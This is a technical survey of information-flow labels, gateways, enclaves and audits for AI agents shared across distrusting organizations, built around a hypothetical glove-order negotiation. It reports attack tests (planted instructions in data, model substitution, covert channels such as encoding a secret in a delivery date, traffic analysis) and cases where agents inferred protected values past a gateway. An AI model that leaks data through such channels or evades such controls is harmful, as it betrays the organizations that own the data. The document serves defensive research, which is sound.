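Either the object's owner trusts the machine, or the machine may act for someone the owner already allows to read the object. When one machine calls code on another, the compiler checks that the called machine may see what it will receive. The called machine then checks the caller's authority at run time. Machines that nobody trusts can still store encrypted copies of popular objects, because the keys stay on the original server.

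These systems need information about what each step of a computation reads. A planner such as CaMeL, which writes its plan as a program, could in principle supply it. But an ordinary call to a language model reads its entire context, so a splitter would have to treat the call as one statement and run it on a machine that every owner trusts. For the glove plan, that again means finding a machine that both H and S trust.

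### Gateways as exporters

A company can put an exporter's checks in a gateway that all of its agents' traffic must pass through. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gateway runs separately from the agent's machine and holds the keys, secrets and policies, which the agent can't read or change. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) holds a signed record of the session's authority and narrows that authority at every delegation. It denies any action it can't store evidence of. *AgenticOS* (2026) also pads outgoing messages and controls their timing to reduce how much an agent can reveal through message size or delay.

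*Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) comes closest to DStar's layout, with a server at each organization that carries its agents' messages to other organizations. It is modeled on email, where the sending domain signs a message. The hospital can use the signature to verify which company sent a plan, but the signature doesn't control what that company does with the hospital's reply.

Gateways also have less information than DStar's exporters. An exporter can query the operating system for the categories a process has taken on. A gateway next to a language model must either track everything the model reads or inspect the model's messages for secrets, and inspection misses rephrased secrets. The hospital can at least track what its own agent reads. If T runs on a proprietary model at another company, the hospital sees only the messages T sends back, not T's prompt, memory or conversations with other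 clients.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows enforcement to be spread over several gateways, as long as together they check every relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them. The hospital's gateway can't meet this condition for actions on T's server. Some protections between agents also need the recipient's cooperation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data to another agent through separate channels. This keeps the data out of the receiving planner's instructions only if the receiving company keeps the channels separate.

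*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tests gateway checks between organizations that have no common authority. Each organization issues certificates to its own agents, and partners exchange only the public keys needed to verify those certificates. A monitor outside the model checks the sender's certificate, the configuration of the agent about to run, and every database read and write.

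The test used 14 kinds of attack and five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The average share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without the monitor to 84% with it, but some of the values behind these averages are inferred. For the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

| Attack | Stopped without the monitor | Stopped with the monitor |
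|---|---|---|
| Secretly replacing the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Using an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Getting another organization to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Hiding instructions in data | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The monitor reliably stopped attacks that failed a definite check, such as an expiry date. It made almost no difference to the last two attacks, in which an agent with valid credentials misuses data it is allowed to read. The glove deal is open to this kind of misuse because T needs permission to read the ceiling. All the simulated organizations ran in one process, with a single monitor that could see every call. Real companies would each have their own monitor and would have to trust some of what the others report.

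### Contracts and audits

The simplest reason to trust T's company is that it has promised to follow the rules and has something to lose if it breaks them. The hospital's contract can forbid the company from reusing the ceiling, and an auditor can check for violations. ATI supports audits with a signed log in which each entry includes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the previous one, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The log stores fingerprints of the data instead of the data itself, so an auditor can check it without reading the hospital's secrets.

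An audit across several companies has to connect their records. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that does this for agents using A2A. In the paper's example, a doctor starts a case, the doctor's agent orders a test, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and an insurer's agent receives a claim. The program fingerprints every event and every link between events, then combines these into one fingerprint for the whole case. An auditor can later recompute that fingerprint without access to any company's systems, and check that each required step is present and in the right order.

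In the tests, the program accepted both valid cases and rejected all 13 altered ones, giving the correct reason each time. This small test checks whether the software follows its rules. The result also depends on a trusted copy of the combined fingerprint, made when the companies saved the evidence. If the party under audit could replace that fingerprint, the check would prove nothing.

These records can show that a claim lacks support, but they can't rule out a secret copy. If an administrator at T's company reads the ceiling from the server's memory, the log of agent messages has no entry for it, and the log's fingerprints all still match. There is also no widely adopted format for audit records across organizations, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards.

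### Attesting the remote software

Hardware can provide evidence about T's server before the hospital sends anything. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Conditional Recall* (2025) says that outsiders can't read the data inside an enclave or tamper with its code or data, but can obtain proof of which code is running, through a process called remote attestation. Zeldovich and colleagues had suggested using hardware attestation to show that a machine runs a genuine exporter, but administrators of DStar had to copy keys by hand.

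Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that a safety check had run on an agent's response. The agent's developer publishes a program f that contains the check and controls everything going into and out of the agent. The agent itself stays private. When f loads, the enclave computes a fingerprint m of its code. After the agent receives input x and gives response r, the enclave signs a document containing m and

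d = Hash(x, r)

The user computes the same two values from the published code and the conversation. If they match and the signature is valid, the published program produced that response to that input.

The test used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclaves. Verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the check's code, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered responses. Running in the enclave made responses and checks 25% to 38% slower. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, though still only 19 cents.

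T's company could use this arrangement to hide its planning method from H and S while proving that a public label checker controls every message. However, the proof shows only which code ran. Llama Guard 3, one of the safety checks in the experiment, caught 54% of unsafe content, and an attested copy would still miss the rest. Because the check is public, a dishonest developer can also search for inputs that fool it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the proof as evidence of safety.

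A more basic problem for the hospital is that the design assumes the developer may see the user's input. In the experiments, the enclave also sent its model calls to an outside provider. Under this design, a label checker could stop the planner from quoting $40 to S, but T's company could still read the figure from incoming traffic. To prevent this, the hospital would have to encrypt the ceiling so that only the enclave could decrypt it, and the model would also have to run inside protected hardware.

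The hospital must also know who produced the evidence. ATI's released software lets one organization check which model, tools and instructions another organization's agent is running, but the evidence comes from the computer that runs the agent. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the software can't detect false evidence if that computer is compromised. With enclaves, the hospital relies on the chip maker or the cloud company instead of T's company.

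### A machine that both sides accept

If attestation can show what a machine runs, the machine no longer has to belong to any of the three companies. H and S can approve a program, check that an enclave is running it, and only then send their figures. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes this for an inventor who must describe an idea to sell it but fears that the buyer will take it without paying. Agents for both sides negotiate inside one enclave. If the enclave is secure, neither side learns more about the other's private input than the final outputs reveal. If the agents reach no deal, the program deletes everything they said.

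Bodea, Misono and colleagues (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025) built Omega, a more general platform that runs many mutually distrusting agents inside one protected virtual machine. Omega also protects the graphics processor that runs the language model. A user can verify a combined fingerprint of the platform, the model and the agents. Software outside the agents checks each message and tool call against a policy, which may list permitted addresses or limit how often an agent can use a tool.

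In tests with an open model, GPT OSS 120B, planted instructions caused a forbidden action in 90% to 100% of attempts without the policies, and never with them. Blocking one of the five kinds of attack required asking the user to confirm the action. However, the agents made the correct tool call in only 81% of the attacked tasks, compared with 99% without an attack. Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than a setup that gave every agent its own protected virtual machine, but 36% more than ordinary containers.

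These results don't yet show that Omega can isolate two companies' agents from each other. The design uses privilege levels in the processor to separate agents from the software that controls them, but the prototype doesn't include this separation, and Bodea and colleagues only estimated its overhead. They also exclude physical attacks and side channels, such as timing leaks. H and S would also need label rules for the plan, because a list of permitted addresses doesn't distinguish a price from a ceiling.

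An enclave helps only if the agents respond sensibly to the evidence for it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models give a total of 2,000 answers to a buyer's questions about an invention. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed.

| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
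| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation failed | 0.09 |

Merely claiming that an enclave existed raised disclosure by almost half. A successful attestation added little to that on average, but its effect varied widely by model. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. The experiment had no real enclave, so the models were reacting to text that anyone could have written. The hospital should therefore use ordinary code, not its agent's model, to verify the attestation and withhold the ceiling if verification fails.

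| Reason to trust T's server | Whom the hospital relies on | What T's company can still do with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and audit | T's company, and whoever enforces the contract | Copy it secretly and risk getting caught |
| Attested checks on T's messages | The hardware or cloud company, and the published code | Read it, if it arrives or leaves unencrypted |
| Jointly approved enclave | The hardware or cloud company, and the approved program | Learn whatever the outputs and side channels reveal |

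The approved enclave gives the hospital the most protection, and a contract can cover the remaining risks. The enclave also requires the most agreement, because H, S and T must settle on the program, its permitted outputs and the hardware before they can discuss the glove order. For a single small order, they may reasonably decide that a contract alone is enough.

T's private planner also needs tight limits on what it can send out. If it may choose any delivery date, for example, it could use the date as a secret code to reveal the hospital's ceiling to the supplier, and the date would look ordinary to the approved program. The program could reduce this leak by choosing the date itself under a fixed rule, but T would then have less freedom to plan.

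### After the recipient has read the data

Suppose a manager at T's company reads the $40 ceiling on a screen and types it into a spreadsheet a year later. The retyped number won't carry the hospital's label, even if every computer involved enforces labels perfectly, because nothing links it to the original.

Neither letting the hospital's certificates expire nor revoking a delegation erases such a copy. Liu and colleagues accept this limit in Fabric by assuming that a compromised machine may misuse anything it receives, including encryption keys. An enclave that deletes the data from a failed negotiation avoids the problem only because nobody outside has read the data yet.

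The hospital's most dependable protection is to send less information. Its agent could give T a budget range instead of the exact ceiling, or a ceiling for this order that reveals little about what the hospital would pay next time.

A recipient may work out a value that it never received. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) tested a gateway that kept protected data from agents as they worked in simulated business software. In four cases, an agent's final answer still contained an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another, an agent used the number of rows in filtered results to learn about data it couldn't see. The hospital therefore has to judge a message by what T could infer from it, and the message's label doesn't record that.

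## Agreeing on what labels mean across organizations

When the hospital's machine labels the $40 ceiling, the planning company's machine has to interpret the label the way the hospital meant it. Companies that have never dealt with each other can't assume this will happen. People use "label negotiation" for several tasks: translating one system's labels into another's, agreeing on terms before anyone sends data, and deciding how to treat data that arrives with no label. The older research covers translation well, but covers agreeing on terms and missing labels much less.

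### Translating categories between machines

Each machine in DStar has its own categories, and a number that stands for a category on the hospital's machine means nothing on T's. Categories therefore also have global names on the network. When the hospital's agent sends the ceiling, the hospital's exporter translates the local category into its global name, h. T's exporter then translates h into a category on T's machine, which T's operating system enforces.

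On the HiStar operating system, the exporter keeps almost no records between messages, because such records could become a covert channel. Programs store the mappings between local and global categories and supply them with each message. A program on T's machine could therefore create a local category a and supply a forged mapping from h to a. If the exporter accepted the mapping, it would mark the incoming ceiling with a. Because the program owns a, it could then remove the mark and send the ceiling anywhere. Zeldovich and colleagues acknowledge that a forged mapping would defeat all the exporter's guarantees.

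To prevent this, the exporter creates a record of each mapping and protects it with two categories that only the exporter owns. Programs can present a mapping but can't create or alter the record, and the exporter rejects any mapping that doesn't match its record.

Any program may request a new local category to represent h. This is harmless because the program gains ownership of the new category only if it already owns h. To link two existing categories, a program must prove that it owns both. If owning the local category a were enough, the program could remove the hospital's restriction as described above. If owning a global category x were enough, it could link x to somebody else's local category. That person's data would then leave the machine marked x, and the program could remove x.

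### When a label depends on a definition

DStar's categories are easy to translate because each one means only that data may not leave without its owner's consent. A label such as "confidential" depends on a definition kept elsewhere, and proving who owns the label doesn't establish that two companies define it the same way.

*Subjects, Not Authors* measured what happens when the definition changes. Its test policy governed a trade document with ten fields, each in a sensitivity class. The researchers made 90 separate changes and checked each against 344,512 possible requests. Six of the changes only moved a field to a less sensitive class, without altering the policy's text. Each of the six made the system allow requests it had previously denied and reduced the number of fields that had to be anonymous from three to two. A checker that compared only the policy texts missed all six. The researchers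 chose the changes to expose this problem, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. But H and S could sign identical policies and still disagree about what the policies cover, unless they also agree on a fixed list of what counts as confidential.

Winsborough and Li suggest in *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2006) that each name include a reference to a document that defines it. The hospital's "confidential" and the supplier's "confidential" would then be different names, though somebody would still have to compare the two documents.

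### Bargaining over the glove plan

Decentralized labels make most bargaining unnecessary, because the join keeps every owner's policy. Neither company has to accept or even understand the other's reasons.

However, the combined policy may permit nothing useful. Only T can read the glove plan, and its label shows whose consent is missing. But Myers and Liskov's model gives H no way to ask for that consent, offer something in return, or make its own consent conditional on the supplier's. There is little research on negotiating labels themselves, and the closest work deals with credentials and data contracts.

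Here is how a short exchange over the plan might go if S also wants a courier, C, to read it.

| Step | Label on the plan if both sides agree | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| T finishes the plan | {H: H, T; S: S, T} | T |
| S proposes that both companies add each other and C | {H: C, H, S, T; S: C, H, S, T} | C, H, S and T |
| H offers to add S but not C | {H: H, S, T; S: C, H, S, T} | H, S and T |

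S can leave the courier, C, in its reader set, because C also needs permission from the hospital, H, to read the plan. The only changes that matter are H adding S to its reader set and S adding H to its own. But if H goes first, S can read the plan and then refuse to add H. T's software could withhold the plan until both consent, but H and S would have to trust T's machine to do so.

The answers can also reveal secrets. Suppose the hospital usually refuses outside readers but accepts the courier when it has less than five days of stock, because fast delivery then matters more. If H agrees to add C, S can infer the shortage and raise its price, and if H refuses, S learns that the hospital isn't short of stock. A counter-offer such as "The courier may read the plan if it can deliver by Thursday" can reveal even more, because it tells S roughly when the gloves will run out.

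A system that tracked implicit flows would give the hospital's answer the same label as the stock figure, so H would need a release rule before it could negotiate other releases. To reveal nothing about its stock, H has to give the same answer however much it has. For example, it could always refuse the courier and accept slower deliveries during a shortage.

Someone outside the negotiation might also be able to tell, without reading the messages, that H and S needed a second round. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) used only the volume, timing and order of messages sent over MCP to identify which of five types of workflow was running. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The 200 workflows were synthetic and easy to tell apart, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

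### Trust negotiation between strangers

Researchers studied a similar problem long before language model agents existed. In *Automated Trust Negotiation*, Winsborough, Seamons and Jones consider software that looks for new suppliers and must establish trust with strangers. The software does this with credentials, which are signed statements about their owner. Each sensitive credential has a policy that specifies what the other side must show first.

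The two sides take turns sending credentials. Each may send only those that the other side's previous message unlocked, so the first credentials sent must need no protection. If each side waits for the other to disclose something first, the negotiation deadlocks.

Under the paper's "eager" strategy, each side sends every credential, relevant or not, as soon as its policy allows. Under the "parsimonious" strategy, the sides request the credentials they need. This discloses fewer credentials, but the requests can reveal sensitive information.

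Winsborough and Li give an example of such a leak. Bob has a credential proving his low income, and his policy is to show it only to registered nonprofits. When SwampLand, a property company, asks him for proof of low income, his software replies by asking for proof that SwampLand is a nonprofit. When SwampLand asks Alice, who has no such credential, her software ends the negotiation. SwampLand never sees Bob's credential, but it can infer from the difference between the two replies that he has one.

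Their remedy is an acknowledgment policy, which a person can attach to an attribute whether or not they have that attribute. If Alice and Bob both attach one to low income, they will both ask SwampLand to prove that it is a nonprofit, and SwampLand can't tell them apart.

Winsborough and Li turn this into a general definition of safety. Let G and G′ be two possible versions of a negotiator, identical except for credentials that the other side isn't entitled to know about. Let R(G, a) be the replies that G gives to a sequence of messages a. A strategy is safe if, for all such G and G′ and every a the other side can send,

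R(G, a) = R(G′, a)

This test closely resembles noninterference, and it also applies to the hospital's answers about the courier. Winsborough and Li proved that the eager strategy passes it, as does a family of strategies that request only relevant credentials.

An acknowledgment policy works only if people with nothing to hide also use it, because otherwise using it suggests a secret. Winsborough and Li therefore want whoever defines an attribute to publish a recommended policy that negotiators can adopt automatically. Even then, someone who knows that people with one credential usually have another can still draw conclusions from what they see.

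Their strategies also can't handle cases where each side requires the other to prove something first. Cryptographic protocols resolve many of these cases, but the paper leaves open whether they can resolve all. H and S have much the same problem when neither wants to be the first to add the other as a reader. The analogy is imperfect because the hospital can trade a reader set, whereas a person either has a credential or doesn't.

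### Contracts for data

Data spaces are networks in which organizations share data under machine-readable contracts. European industry has built several, including Catena-X for car manufacturing. Each participant runs a program called a connector. A provider attaches two policies to its data (*A Service Architecture for Dataspaces*, 2025). The access policy determines which connectors can see the provider's offer, and the usage policy determines how a consumer may use the data. Both policies use a standard format, the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL).

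The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group's *Dataspace Protocol* (2025) standardizes how connectors publish data, negotiate agreements and exchange data. Both sides track the state of a negotiation, such as "requested" or "offered". If their states differ, the negotiation ends and the two sides have to start again.

The specifications leave some room to bargain. The International Data Spaces Association's *Contract Negotiation* allows a consumer's request to differ from the provider's offer, although its simplest procedure only lets the provider accept or reject the request. NATO's *Contract Offer Message* describes a message that a provider can use to answer a request with its own offer, and NATO's data space profile makes that message mandatory.

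The software may not support bargaining over terms. *Subjects, Not Authors* reports twelve test negotiations on the open-source connector that Catena-X uses. In four of them the consumer asked for broader permission than the provider had published, and in one it asked for narrower permission. The provider's connector accepted all five requests, but each time it sent back an agreement containing its published policy. The consumer's connector then rejected the agreement because it didn't match the request. The consumer could only accept the published terms or go without an agreement, even when it wanted to do less with the data.

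Software that bargained would need to compare policies. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) treats the consumer's request as a second policy and defines when it conflicts with the provider's, so the parties can detect conflicts before exchanging data. Reader sets are much easier to compare than ODRL policies, which can also restrict things like location. A request to share the hospital's data is acceptable if it names only readers that H already allows.

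One advantage of data spaces for agents is that the connector checks credentials itself. In the simulated data space of *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026), agents request data, but the provider's connector verifies the consumer's location and organization type, regardless of what the agents' models output. However, everyone has to trust the single issuer that signs the credentials, and H, S and T have no such issuer.

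Agreeing on a duty also doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. The connector in *Subjects, Not Authors* controls whether a transfer happens, but it doesn't change the data to fulfill a duty such as anonymization. The standard vocabulary had no term for removing fields of a given sensitivity class, so the researchers added one. Protected fields reached the agent's model in all 105 test cases when the researchers only told the agent about the duty, and in none when separate software removed the fields first.

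### The Regulatory Context Protocol

The Regulatory Context Protocol (RCP) adds sensitivity labels to A2A for companies that want to license a nuclear reactor and the US regulator that reviews their applications. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, require the sender to mark all data with one of four classes:

- public, which is the default
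- proprietary, for trade secrets and commercial information
- safeguards information, which needs extra physical and access controls
- controlled unclassified information, which has security-related handling rules.

Withholding data marked proprietary requires a legal justification, and the protocol recommends providing a public summary. A neutral host stores every message in a permanent record, and each entry's class determines who may read it. Agents announce which version of RCP they use and refuse to start if their versions are incompatible.

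The two sides don't have to negotiate what "proprietary" means, because federal regulations already define it. This is probably the main reason the design is workable, but it is hard to copy elsewhere because, for example, no regulation defines what a glove supplier may call confidential. RCP's classes also don't name an owner. That causes little trouble when one applicant deals with one regulator, but in the glove plan it would have the same drawback as a bare reader list. Both sides also have to trust the host.

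Dave and colleagues tested RCP in a mock review of fault-detection software. In one exchange of four messages, all public, the regulator's agent asked about the software's alarm settings and then asked a follow-up question. The applicant's agent answered both within two minutes, compared with the 60 to 90 days that a formal request typically takes.

In another exchange, the agent asked how the applicant had validated the software. After two proprietary answers showed that the documentation was incomplete, the agent drafted a formal request for a human reviewer to approve. The draft was labeled public, even though it said that two earlier inquiries had not produced adequate documentation. Under the join rule, a statement based on proprietary answers would stay proprietary until the applicant released it. Under RCP, too, an inquiry that refers to proprietary data inherits the stricter class.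 The regulator may be entitled to publish its conclusion, but the human reviewer checks only the request's technical content and legal basis, so nobody clearly decided to release this information.

The reported savings come from a model, not from the pilot. For a full design review, Dave and colleagues project the following.

| | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Current process | $89 million | 42 months |
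| Each side uses agents, but people exchange the documents | $54–73 million | 21 months |
| Agents communicate through RCP | $21–44 million | 15 months |

The cost estimates depend on Dave and colleagues' own estimate of how much work agents can take over. The pilot also didn't measure how often agents choose the wrong label. Because the default is public, an agent that fails to recognize a trade secret may publish it. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still write a message that discloses too much.

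### Other labels for A2A and MCP

According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), MCP has no field for the sensitivity of the data that a server may handle. The paper proposes an extension in which the agent's side checks a server's clearance before using the server.

*Anumati* (2026) adds usage policies to MCP and A2A. In its MCP version, a server publishes a policy document and can require callers to accept it. The document comes with a fingerprint of its text, which identifies exactly what the caller accepted. Each tool can list the clauses that apply to it, so the caller doesn't have to evaluate the whole document every time. As with the data space connector, though, the caller accepts terms that the other side has written.

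*LDP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, argues that adding custom fields to A2A doesn't work well because the receiving agent can't negotiate which fields it supports, and nothing specifies what happens when a field fails. RCP's version check avoids some of these misunderstandings by stopping the conversation before it starts. Agents can negotiate through ordinary A2A messages, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that the specification doesn't define a negotiation. H and S could use A2A to send each other proposed reader sets, but they would first have to agree on a proposal's format and when it becomes binding.

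### Data that arrives without a label

In DStar, a message with no secrecy categories can go to anyone. RCP also treats unmarked data as public. This is reasonable if owners label everything they want to protect, but an agent may read an old email or spreadsheet that nobody labeled.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP servers tag the data they supply, with "unsure" as an allowed tag. The system would block private data from reaching a tool that writes to the outside world, and ask for confirmation when a tag is "unsure". (APPA's partial labels similarly postpone the decision until an action depends on it.) The paper expects that a company can trust the tags on its own tools, but says that an open market would need some other basis for trust.

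With decentralized labels, T could treat an unlabeled message from S as {S: S, T}, which makes S the owner and lets only S and T read it. T doesn't need permission to do this, and S can loosen the label later if it meant the message to be public. If T wrongly treated the message as public, it might be too late to fix the mistake. The stricter default still fails if S forwards a price that belongs to a rival supplier, R, because the label won't list R as an owner.

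T can also accept some labels from strangers without trusting them. If S says that only S and T may read a message, following that rule can't expose anyone's data. If S says that R has agreed to a release, T should be more careful and ask for R's signature. Restrictions can also cause trouble through label creep. A hostile supplier could use a strict label to stop T from writing to its other clients, so T should check the label before letting its model read the message.

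## What decentralized enforcement costs as systems grow

A company that enforces labels pays for the computing time of every check and for people to write the labels, decide what to release and work out why a legitimate message didn't go through. The best measurements of computing time come from systems built between 2005 and 2009. Current hardware would run them faster, so their slowdown relative to unprotected software is more useful than the absolute times.

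### Slowdowns on ordinary tasks

In 2008, Zeldovich and colleagues found that a 2.4 GHz Xeon machine took 1.37 ms to sign a DStar certificate for trusting another machine with a category, and 0.012 ms to verify one. A message without labels took up 200 bytes, while a message with one category, its certificate and the mapping to a local category took up 1,348 bytes, mainly because DStar names categories and exporters with long public keys.

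Whole applications slow down more than these figures suggest, because the system also has to isolate programs and carry messages between them. The table compares six tasks with and without label enforcement. Aeolus, in the last row, is an MIT platform for distributed applications. *Information Flow for Secure Distributed Applications* (Cheng, 2009) describes and measures it.

| System | Year and processor | Task | Without it | With it |
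|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiStar | 2006, 2.4 GHz Athlon 64 | Compiling an operating system kernel | 4.7 s | 6.2 s |
| Flume | 2007, 2.3 GHz Xeon | Serving wiki pages | 33.2 per second | 18.8 per second |
| DStar, one machine | 2008, 2.4 GHz Xeon | Making PDF files | 7.6 per second | 5.2 per second |
| DStar, one machine | 2008, 2.4 GHz Xeon | Returning a text file | 110.3 per second | 17.0 per second |
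| Fabric | 2009, 2.6 GHz Pentium 4 | Loading a course web page | 19 ms | 35 ms |
| Aeolus | 2009, 2.5 GHz quad-core Intel | Totaling a shopping cart | 16.7 ms | 19.9 to 22.3 ms |

The two DStar rows show that the relative slowdown depends mostly on how much work each request involves. Judging by these rates, the protected server needed 50 to 60 ms more per request than the ordinary Linux server in both cases, which is a much smaller proportional increase for a PDF than for a short text file. The pattern is the same in HiStar, where starting a new program took 1.35 ms, compared with 0.18 ms on Linux, but scanning a 100 MB file for viruses took 18.7 seconds with or without isolation.

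Spreading the PDF service over several machines let it handle more requests, but increased the wait for a lone user from 194 ms to 511 ms per file. Conventional isolation also added overhead. When Zeldovich and colleagues ran the ordinary Linux web server inside a virtual machine, it made 4.7 PDFs per second, and malicious application code could still have disclosed one user's data to another. Preventing that would have required a separate virtual machine for every request.

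The Fabric row exaggerates the cost of labels because Fabric also stored its data on another machine and protected updates with transactions, while the plain Java version kept everything in memory.

### A message with 50 categories

Suppose T, the planning agent, sends a plan that draws on data from 50 companies, each with its own category, certificate and mapping. In DStar's format, each category adds 1,148 bytes to the basic 200:

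200 + 50 × 1,148 = 57,600 bytes

The message is about 58 kB without compression. Verifying the 50 certificates would take 50 × 0.012 = 0.6 ms, and sending the message over DStar's 100-megabit test network would take about 4.6 ms.

If T's model takes two seconds to write the plan, verification adds 0.03% to that time. Two seconds is an assumption, and probably a low one for a long task. Signing 50 new certificates would add up to 69 ms of work, but each company would sign its own, so the signing could happen in parallel.

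The estimate leaves out several things:

- If T's company extends the trust to another machine, each category needs a second certificate, which adds another 36 kB.
- Creating a category and reserving memory on the other machine takes several exchanges of messages.
- Compression would help. DStar's compressed sizes suggest about 22 kB for 50 categories. Compressing a whole connection would save more, but Zeldovich and colleagues warn that one program could then learn from its own speed whether its messages resemble another program's.

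More importantly, the estimate holds only if all 50 companies have already decided to trust the receiving machine. Making those decisions takes much more work than checking the certificates.

### Programs that serve everyone

It would be unusual for a single message to have fifty categories in its label. Krohn and colleagues report that Flume's labels had fewer than five tags in practice. Programs that handle everybody's data are the ones with long labels.

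The clearest example is Asbestos, which ran a web server on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 in 2005. It used two categories to isolate each user, so with 10,000 users' sessions in memory, the labels of some trusted components had more than 20,000 entries. At about 3,000 sessions, the system spent more time on labels and messages between programs than on its network software. With one session, it handled more connections per second than Apache, a standard web server that did not isolate users in this test, but with 10,000 it handled only about half as many.

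In Asbestos, enforcement overhead grew in proportion to label length, but better engineering seems to have removed much of it. A later version supported up to 145,000 users with connection rates similar to Apache's. T would resemble Asbestos's trusted components, since a planner with 10,000 clients needs the right to read data from each of them.

Flume shortens such lists with groups. A program that publishes part of every user's profile can hold one group instead of a separate right for each user, and new users add their rights to the group. Aeolus speeds up checks by caching earlier results locally. Queries to its central authority server took longer as the chain of delegations grew, and the cache was 47 times faster than the server for a chain with one principal and 205 times faster for a chain of ten.

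Revocation makes the caches harder to manage. Cheng's Aeolus attaches a version number to every message so that a machine with outdated delegation records updates them before checking authority. A long-running program also keeps a list of the delegations it relies on, and Aeolus rechecks them all whenever the program uses its authority.

Flume's groups and Aeolus's delegations each depend on a central registry. The hospital, H, and the glove supplier, S, have no registry they both trust, so they would have to keep separate records and ask each other for missing ones, which is slower and can reveal who is doing business with whom.

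Connections between machines can also become slow to open. *Decentralized Information Flow Control on a Cluster* (Cliffer, 2007) extended Flume to several computers under one administrator. Sending a short message and getting a reply took 1.34 ms, compared with 0.43 ms without Flume, and large transfers were about as fast as before. But opening a new connection took 201 ms, almost 250 times as long as usual.

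On an untrusted network, this version of Flume also kept an encrypted tunnel open between every pair of machines, so ten machines needed 45 tunnels and 100 machines needed 4,950. Cliffer suggests opening tunnels only when needed. This would help agents that rarely deal with the same partner twice, although they would have to set up a new tunnel almost every time.

### Changing existing programs

Programmers who want to use Jif, the language with Myers and Liskov's labels, have to rewrite their applications in it. Flume's designers wanted to avoid this, and tested their approach on MoinMoin, a wiki with about 91,000 lines of code. They changed about 1,000 lines and added about 1,000 more, together about 2% of the original code. The modified wiki was 43% slower than the original at serving pages and 34% slower at saving changes.

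The MoinMoin wiki checked permission to read a page in 41 places, and a programmer could easily forget a check. Flume replaced these checks with a security module of about 1,000 lines. Krohn and colleagues confirmed that two known bugs in the wiki's own checks remained but could no longer reveal private pages.

Fabric's developers moved part of a university's course management system to their platform. An undergraduate who didn't know Fabric did the last stage in under two weeks, adding fewer than 50 lines to a 23,000-line Java version. However, the developers left a full port with fine-grained labels for later, so this is little evidence of how much work it takes to label data for several institutions that distrust each other.

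Porting a shared calendar of about 1,800 lines from Jif to Fabric made 414 lines of database code unnecessary, because Fabric has built-in storage. But the user-account code had to be reorganized so that all the fields in a record had the same label, and the compiler required adding run-time checks of labels and principals. Even a program with complete labels therefore needed new security code when it moved to machines that didn't trust one another.

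DStar leaves more of this work to the application. Its web server has to reserve memory on every machine it uses and create the certificates that let machines trust each other. An application that needs several data servers must do this for each of them. Zeldovich and colleagues added 740 lines of code to distribute their web server, and they call the manual setup of each new machine tedious.

### Blocked flows and declassifiers

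Some of MoinMoin's features stopped working under Flume, including its search index, hit counters and support for other languages. A hit counter writes to a shared file, so a program that has read a private page could use it to leak information. Krohn and colleagues say that a specialized declassifier could restore each feature. Someone would have to write each one and decide, for example, how much a hit count may reveal.

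Such problems are harder to fix when the software belongs to separate organizations. One of Cheng's case studies is a store kiosk that offers shoppers personal coupons, using software from five organizations. A sales analysis company reads figures from competing stores and returns only the general trend. By the time its program finishes, the program also carries a label from the store that asked, so it can't write to the company's billing log. Only the store can remove that label, so the company needs the store's permission to record that the store used the service. T's company could have the same trouble billing for the glove plan.

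Cheng found that small pieces of code with narrow authority suited these organizations better than broad delegations. Each store can inspect the code that releases the sales trend before trusting that code with its figures. The code runs only if it carries a valid signature from a particular key. Whoever holds that key could presumably sign a changed version, which the stores would need to review, and every new store adds another reviewer.

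The labels also caught mistakes. If a program fetched Bob's profile instead of Alice's, the kiosk couldn't display the resulting coupons to Alice. But it can be difficult for the programmer to find out why the screen is blank. According to Efstathopoulos and Kohler (2008), an ordinary programming error may look the same as an attempt to break the policy, and the system can't give developers the details because those could leak the secret.

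Some designs handle a forbidden flow by stopping the whole program. *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us* (Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues, 2013) calls this unrealistic for long-running servers and proposes ways for programs to recover. If T shut down, one client's bad message would interrupt the service for all the others. Agents can look for another way to finish a blocked task, as APPA's do, but each attempt requires another model call, which at two seconds takes far longer than any of the label checks.

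### Code that stays trusted

Flume's 1,000-line security module is about 1% of the size of the wiki it protects, but that figure excludes the operating system. Flume runs on ordinary Linux or OpenBSD, and an attacker who gains full control of either can bypass every label. HiStar reduced this risk with a new kernel of fewer than 16,000 lines, but a new operating system doesn't automatically get the hardware support and improvements that Linux receives.

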